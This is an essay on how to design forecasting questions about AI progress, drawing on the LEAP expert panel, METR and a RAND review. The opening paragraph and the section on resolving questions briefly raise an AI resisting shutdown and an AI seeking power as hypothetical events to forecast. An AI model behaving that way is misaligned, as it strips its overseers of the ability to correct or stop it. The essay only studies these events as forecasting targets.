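One reason for doubt is that very different events can count as a "yes". Rosenberg and colleagues consider the question of whether an AI will resist being shut down. A worried person may imagine a system holding out against a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless incident that technically meets the criteria. If the harmless incident happens, the worried person may not raise their estimate as they had predicted.

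Real changes of mind also often have several causes at once. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the study, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public reacted to AI risk after GPT-4's release. No single question with a threshold would have captured those reactions.

Experts may also have no exact belief to report. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a proposal that builds on the institute's work, points out that it is hard to get almost anyone to express their beliefs as probabilities.

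### Conditional beliefs and causes

On a question about AI regulation, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 18% if the answer was "yes" and about 28% if it was "no". A world that passes such regulation may also have more cautious companies and better cooperation between governments, which would lower the risk even if the regulation did nothing. The ten-point difference therefore doesn't show how much participants thought the regulation itself would reduce the risk.

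The bias can go the other way. Governments might regulate because AI had done something frightening, and a forecaster could then reasonably be more worried after a law passed, even if the law itself reduced the risk. The survey asked for beliefs "conditional on this question resolving positively". Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people could read this as asking about the effect of the event alone or about everything the event would imply, and they think most participants read it the second way. That reading is right for diagnostic value, because a warning sign only has to correlate with the outcome, but a government choosing a policy needs to know the policy's effect.

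### Informative questions are hard to resolve

Anyone can resolve the question about US economic growth from official statistics, but it had no value. Another question asked whether researchers would find a theoretical solution to the alignment problem by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would have fallen from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would not have changed. A panel chosen by the concerned group would resolve that question by judging whether the solution should work.

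The METR question is only somewhat better. Somebody has to run the tests, decide what counts as operating "in the wild", and publish the result. METR needed OpenAI's approval before it published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol, and similar agreements could delay an alarming result or keep it from the public. Another high-value question from the interviews is whether developers will have to disable an AI that seeks power, but outsiders might never learn that this had happened.

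Timing causes a similar problem. The most valuable question to the concerned group, at 8.9% of the maximum, was whether economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070. The answer may come too late to be useful as a warning. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the interview questions to the public in a tournament that ends in July 2100.

Platforms that require strict criteria will tend to exclude questions like these. The post *long list of ai questions* separates questions suitable for a forecasting tournament from those that nobody could resolve with reasonable effort, but calls the boundary fairly arbitrary. Strict criteria might allow the growth question and exclude the alignment question, even though only the alignment question would change anybody's mind.

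### Good forecasters and distant questions

Even if the questions are right, it is unclear who should answer them. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that people with excellent short-range forecasting records are an imperfect fit for long-range questions about AI.

He points out that forecasters improve by predicting, checking and correcting, which they can't do often when each answer takes decades. They may also learn habits that work only over short periods. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for forecasting next month's news but may be bad advice for 2070, and forecasters who don't know where their intuitions came from won't know when to drop them. Like the "no change" rule in the 2022 tournament, the habit of treating a rare disaster as impossible will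 produce an excellent record until one happens.

Good forecasters also disagree with each other. Sempere notes that Samotsvety expected AI to bring much more change than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did. The view an organiser gets from superforecasters may therefore depend on whom they invite.

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' caution made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology, so the results don't show whether caution would help or hurt on a question about 2100.

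Sempere's argument has several replies, some of which he makes himself. Domain experts don't get feedback on the year 2100 either, so his argument isn't evidence that anyone else would do better. Sempere thinks forecasting "does OK" compared with alternatives such as books, theoretical arguments and deference to well-known thinkers. He also warns that scenario planning could be worse, because it may assume even more about what is coming.

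He mentions that experts who forecast slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead achieved a Brier score of 0.07. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because these were the forecasts about borders and nuclear weapons described earlier, and predicting "no change" also scores well on them.

A stronger reply is that diagnostic questions separate the short-term forecast from the long-term one. The chance that METR will report certain abilities by 2030 is a forecast over a few years, which is closer to what superforecasters have practised, and people can score it soon afterwards. Forecasters need a view about 2100 only to say what they would believe given each possible answer, and each camp can supply its own. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but if those conditional beliefs are guesses, any estimate of the question's diagnostic value is also a guess.

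Sempere also considers an option that needs fewer resources, which he calls a Faustian bargain. Organisers could ask the same people short-term and long-term questions, wait for the short-term ones to resolve, and give more weight to the long-term forecasts of whoever did best on them. This weighting would probably have made little difference in the 2022 tournament, where the correlation was missing.

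## How should a set of questions be put together?

Forecasting questions are often either easy to resolve or likely to change people's minds, but not both. An organiser who asks several questions can include some of each kind. Reading the answers together may also show why a prediction about AI failed.

### LEAP's five categories

Murphy and colleagues sort LEAP's questions into AI inputs, capabilities, adoption, impacts and scenarios. The table gives an example of each. The forecasts are experts' medians, except in the last row, which gives an average:

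| Category | Example | Level when asked | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of US electricity used for AI | 1% | 7% |
| Capabilities | Best score on FrontierMath | 19% | 75% |
| Adoption | Share of US work hours in which people use generative AI | 4.1% | 18% |
| Impacts | Share of new hires at 15 large technology companies with at most a year's experience | 7% | About 7% |
| Scenarios | Share of LEAP's experts who will choose "rapid" progress | – | 23% |

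Someone who expects AI to transform the economy usually thinks that companies will spend more on AI, their systems will improve, people will use the systems, and then jobs and output will change. The first four categories each cover one of these steps. If electricity use rises as forecast but benchmark scores don't, extra computing power is probably producing less progress than before. If scores rise but work hours don't, the obstacle is more likely to be cost, reliability or habit. Scenario questions ask for an overall judgment, which may include developments that no single series covers.

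A question can belong to a category and still measure it badly. LEAP's question about private AI investment uses a series from Our World in Data, in which the total for 2024 was $130 billion. The series leaves out spending by publicly traded companies, companies' internal research and the construction of data centres. The experts' forecast of $260 billion by 2030 could therefore be right even if total spending on AI grew much faster.

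LEAP's fourth survey combined several categories of question to study whether AI will speed up AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes questions about a programming benchmark, entry-level hiring, data-centre capacity and the value of AI companies per employee. The median expert expected value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030. Such a rise could mean that AI is doing work that used to need more staff, but it could also mean that investors are overpaying, as some panellists argued. Revenue per employee would have been a better test, because a stock-market bubble affects it less directly.

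### Five questions that count as one and a half

Related questions give less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose the errors on n questions all have variance v, and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the average error is then

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With m independent questions, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of questions:

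m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For five benchmark questions with r = 0.6, this is 5/3.4, or about one and a half. The correlation of 0.6 is only an illustration, but even small correlations matter in a large set:

| Number of questions | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Adding a sixth benchmark question with the same correlation raises the effective number of questions only from 1.47 to 1.50, while adding one whose errors are uncorrelated with the others' raises it to 2.0, even if all six count equally in the average. The extra benchmark question may still be worth including as a check in case one of the others turns out to be faulty.

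The relevant correlation is between forecasting errors, not outcomes. Two benchmark scores may rise together for years, but if forecasters expected the rise, their errors on the two scores may be only weakly correlated. Organisers can estimate this correlation only from resolved questions, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the field has too few of those.

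Even with independent questions, a small difference in skill is hard to detect. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems by an average of 0.26 points per question. The results varied so much from question to question that the p-value was 0.935. If the gap and the variation stayed the same, the difference would become statistically significant only with nearly 600 times as many questions. A year earlier, the professionals had won by about 20 points, and a question set of ordinary size was enough to detect the difference.

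### Months or years

Questions that resolve within months let organisers score forecasters and correct bad wording early. But people often agree about the near future, so the answers may do little to settle their disagreements.

LEAP's question about work hours shows the trade-off. The experts disagreed much more about 2030 than about 2025, but nobody can score the 2030 forecasts for years. Murphy and colleagues combined all the experts' forecasts for each year into one distribution and separated each expert's own uncertainty from the disagreement between experts. The combined distribution had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points for 2025 and 22 for 2030, and disagreement accounted for 35% and 47% of the variance, respectively. Disagreement alone had a standard deviation of about 3 points for 2025 and 15 for 2030.

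LEAP often asks about several dates, which gives some of both benefits. However, forecasts of one series for 2026, 2028 and 2031 shouldn't count as three independent tests, because a single early surprise could make all three too low.

### Repeating a question or asking a new one

In spring 2026, LEAP for the first time repeated a question from its first survey. It asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

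Because the same people answered, the rise can't come from a change in who was on the panel. But 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one, so many large changes cancelled out. Some of these people may have learned something, while others may have given a different answer because the question was vague. LEAP could find out how often vagueness is the cause by asking a small group the same question twice within a few weeks.

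Repeating a question also has drawbacks. Every repeat takes the place of a new question, and some panellists may read the first round's results and move towards the published average without new evidence about AI. Repeating is most useful for questions about long-term beliefs, because organisers want to know whether short-term results changed them. Events that nobody had thought of a year earlier, such as a company shelving a finished model, need new questions.

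### Thresholds or full distributions

A forecaster can answer a threshold question with one number, but the organiser has to choose the threshold. A forecaster who gives a full distribution answers every threshold question at once, though this takes longer and many people find it difficult.

LEAP's three quantiles are a compromise, and they capture little about extreme outcomes. For work hours in 2030, the experts' median answers were 9%, 18% and 28%. Two people could both give those numbers even if one saw a 1% chance that the share would exceed half of all work hours and the other saw a 15% chance. LEAP would give them identical scores even if the outcome were 60%. Murphy and colleagues had to fit a curve to each person's quantiles to estimate the rest of the distribution, and they acknowledge that the extremes depend on the type of curve.

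If an extreme outcome is the main reason for asking, it is probably best to collect the three quantiles and add one threshold question about that outcome.

### Should forecasters see the past data?

Where past values exist, LEAP shows them to panellists on the screen where they enter forecasts. This saves time, but a mistake in the data affects every panellist. For the work-hours question, LEAP gave a starting level of 2%, based on an early version of a working paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%.

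The paper describes the forecast of 18% as more than four times the current level, but the panellists were shown 2% as the current level, so they were forecasting a ninefold increase. If they reached 18% by multiplying, they would have forecast 37% from the corrected starting level. If they added 16 points, they would have forecast 20%. If they thought directly about the level in 2030, they might not have changed their answer.

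No published experiment appears to have shown past data to only a random half of forecasters on AI questions. Experiments on other subjects suggest that displayed numbers can greatly affect people's answers. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) used numerical anchors to change how likely people thought a recession was. One pair of anchors shifted the average answer by 16 percentage points, 4.6 times as much as the anchors in an earlier round.

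*Fooling with facts* (2019) is closer to LEAP's situation, because it gave different factual hints to two groups of players in an online forecasting game. The hints made the groups' forecasts diverge, although more players resisted the most extreme hints. In 12 further questions, the hint was an invented prediction from a member of the game's staff, and the effect was even larger. Showing a panel other people's forecasts may therefore be riskier than showing it data.

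People can also misread accurate data. Theocharis, Smith and Harvey (2018), in *The influence of graphical format on judgmental forecasting accuracy*, gave people real time series that had no trend and whose values were independent of each other. The best forecast was the average, but people's forecasts were too close to the last value. If people do the same with a rising series, their forecasts will be too low. This might help explain why the LEAP panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon were below even the slowest trend, but this is a guess, and the panellists may have had other reasons.

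*Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market Reveals Lack of Anchoring* (2014), however, reports no anchoring when participants in a prediction market gave their forecasts as ranges.

Showing panellists the past data still seems the better default. Without it, some would look up the latest value and others wouldn't, so the forecasts would partly reflect who had time to search. LEAP could easily test how showing the data affects forecasts by hiding it from a random half of its panel on one question per survey.

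### More questions or more thought

LEAP's experts spend about eight minutes on each question, and superforecasters spend about twice as long. Doubling the number of questions would either halve the time people spend on each or cause more people to drop out.

Researchers could instead write 12 questions and give each person a random six. The panel then covers twice as much in the same time, but each question gets half as many answers, which makes the uncertainty from sampling about 40% larger. Researchers would also lose some comparisons, because fewer people would have answered any given pair of questions. This seems worthwhile for a group as large as LEAP's experts, but not for a study with eight superforecasters.

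Extra questions also help in case some turn out to be unusable. Murphy and colleagues had to drop one about the use of AI in school lessons because so many panellists misunderstood it.

### What the 2026 review recommends

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which the research organisation RAND published in April 2026, recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead. Organisers would record the accuracy of machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately. They could then give more weight to the long-range forecasts of whoever did best, though the review calls how to do this an open problem. The 2022 tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs, which is a reason to solve that problem before relying on the weights.

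The review also recommends standard question formats and resolution criteria, so that researchers can compare forecasts from different platforms. This would help, but standard wording can also hide how much the answers depend on it. If surveys had only included the question of when AI could do all tasks, nobody would have discovered how much later people's estimates are when the question is about all occupations. Organisers could give most respondents the standard wording and a random minority a different one.

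The review also recommends benchmarks with hidden and regularly refreshed tasks, better data on how often people use AI for different kinds of work, and measures of how much AI research is done by AI systems. AI companies hold much of the data for that last measure and may not want to share it. Another recommendation is to ask conditional questions that connect forecasts to decisions, such as how progress would change under a different investment policy.

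These are informed judgments, not results from a new study. Language models drafted most of the text, and RAND's researchers directed and checked it. The review also acknowledges that most of this infrastructure will come too late to matter if AGI arrives within a few years.

It warns against letting milestones trigger a policy automatically, because people will dispute what a milestone means when it is reached. Question writers can still reduce these disputes by recording in advance what each surprising answer would suggest.

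### An example: eight questions about software work

The invented set of questions below is about how much software work AI will do. Forecasters answer in January 2027, and all the questions resolve within 24 months.

| Question | Resolution source | Fallback | What a surprise would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend:** What will be the best score on Epoch AI's software engineering index at the end of 2027? | The first score Epoch AI publishes for each model | Epoch AI's general index | The pace of progress has changed, or the benchmarks in the index have |
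| **Break in the trend:** Will that score be below 177? Will it be above 195? | The same scores | The general index, with limits of 176 and 194 | Below 177, a return to the slower pace before 2024; above 195, a new speed-up |
| **Real projects:** What share of AI-written changes will the people who maintain open-source software accept without major rewriting? | A blind review of 200 changes in 20 projects during late 2027, paid for by the organisers | Three outside engineers judge a sample of the same changes | If the share is low but the index is high, benchmark gains don't carry over to real work |
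| **Adoption:** In what share of working hours will US software developers use generative AI in late 2027? | The survey behind LEAP's work-hours question, if it reports developers separately | A polling company puts the same questions to developers | If use is low but AI does well in real projects, something other than ability is holding it back |
| **Economic effect:** What share of new hires at 15 large technology companies in 2027 will have at most a year's experience? | The data behind LEAP's hiring question | Outside economists calculate the share from public career profiles | A return to 15% would count against AI as a lasting cause of low hiring |
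| **Conditional:** What will that hiring share be in 2028 if maintainers accept at least 60% of the AI-written changes, and what if they accept fewer? | The project review, then the hiring data a year later | The fallbacks for those two sources | Ability and hiring are more or less closely connected than forecasters thought |
| **Metaprediction:** How likely is it that most panellists will agree in January 2028 that AI can do most of a typical developer's work unaided? | A vote by the panel | Cancel the question if fewer than half vote | The panel's standards, or its view of AI, changed unexpectedly |
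| **Direct belief:** How likely do you think it is that AI will be able to do this by the end of 2027? | None, so nobody scores it | Ask for each person's view again in January 2028 | A large gap from the metaprediction means that people expect the panel to judge wrongly |

The organisers should publish the naive forecast for the trend question before anyone answers. In mid-September 2026, the best software engineering score was 167, for Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's general index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. At that pace, the software engineering score would rise 19 points in the 15 and a half months to the end of 2027, reaching 186. The same calculation for the general index, starting from 166, gives 185. If the software index has a long enough history, the organisers should use its own pace instead of the general index's, but they should make that change only before the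 survey opens.

The break question uses the same score, so it adds no independent evidence about AI. It shows how likely people think an extreme result is, which the trend question doesn't show because it collects only the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. The lower limit is where the index would be if it returned to its earlier pace of 8 points a year.

It helps to include questions about real projects, because performance on them can differ from what benchmark scores suggest. The RAND review cites a randomised trial by METR in which experienced developers took 19% longer to finish their work when they used AI tools from early 2025. A forecaster who looked only at benchmark scores would probably have expected the tools to save time. The delay may have come partly from learning to use the tools, and newer systems may give a different result.

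The review of AI-written changes would be expensive and still imprecise. Some maintainers are stricter than others, so ten results from one project aren't independent. If they are correlated at 0.1, ten changes carry about as much information as five independent ones, and all 200 carry about as much as 105. If half of the changes are accepted, the standard error is then about 5 percentage points, so a forecast that misses the measured rate by four points may have been right. The criteria must also specify the models, the harness and the spending limit before the work starts.

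The hiring question has a different weakness. The share was 15% in both 2019 and 2023, and some LEAP panellists thought the wider economy could explain later changes. An organiser could add a comparison with companies that employ few developers. If hiring of beginners fell just as much at those companies, AI coding tools would be a less likely cause.

On the conditional question, the panel might expect a hiring share of 6% if maintainers accept most of the changes and 9% if they don't. The three-point difference doesn't show how better AI would affect hiring, since an investment boom could both improve AI and increase hiring. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls this a known flaw of conditional forecasts. Only one of the two answers can be scored, because only one condition will occur. Prediction markets have the same problem and must refund bets whose condition isn't met.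 LEAP already uses such conditions, and in its survey on major risks the Forecasting Research Institute asked for many forecasts under specific scenarios of AI progress.

The question about people's own beliefs should come before the metaprediction. Some LEAP panellists seem to have confused the two, and someone who has just stated their own view is more likely to notice that the next question is about the panel.

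The engineer who expects AI to automate most office work and the economist who expects little effect outside programming could give the same forecast for the trend question. They would probably differ on hiring, and their answers to the conditional question would show whether they also disagree about how more capable AI would affect it. If the index reaches 186 and maintainers accept 70% of the changes, but hiring of beginners returns to 15%, the engineer will have been right about the technology but wrong about this effect on jobs. If the index reaches 186 but maintainers accept only 20%, the index was a poor guide to real work, and the hiring figure is weak evidence of what more capable AI would do.

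The set would be a poor way to rank forecasters. Seven of the eight questions can be scored, and if their errors have an average correlation of 0.3, they provide only as much information as 2.5 independent questions. To compare individuals, the organisers would have to combine the results with those of many other sets, preferably on other subjects.
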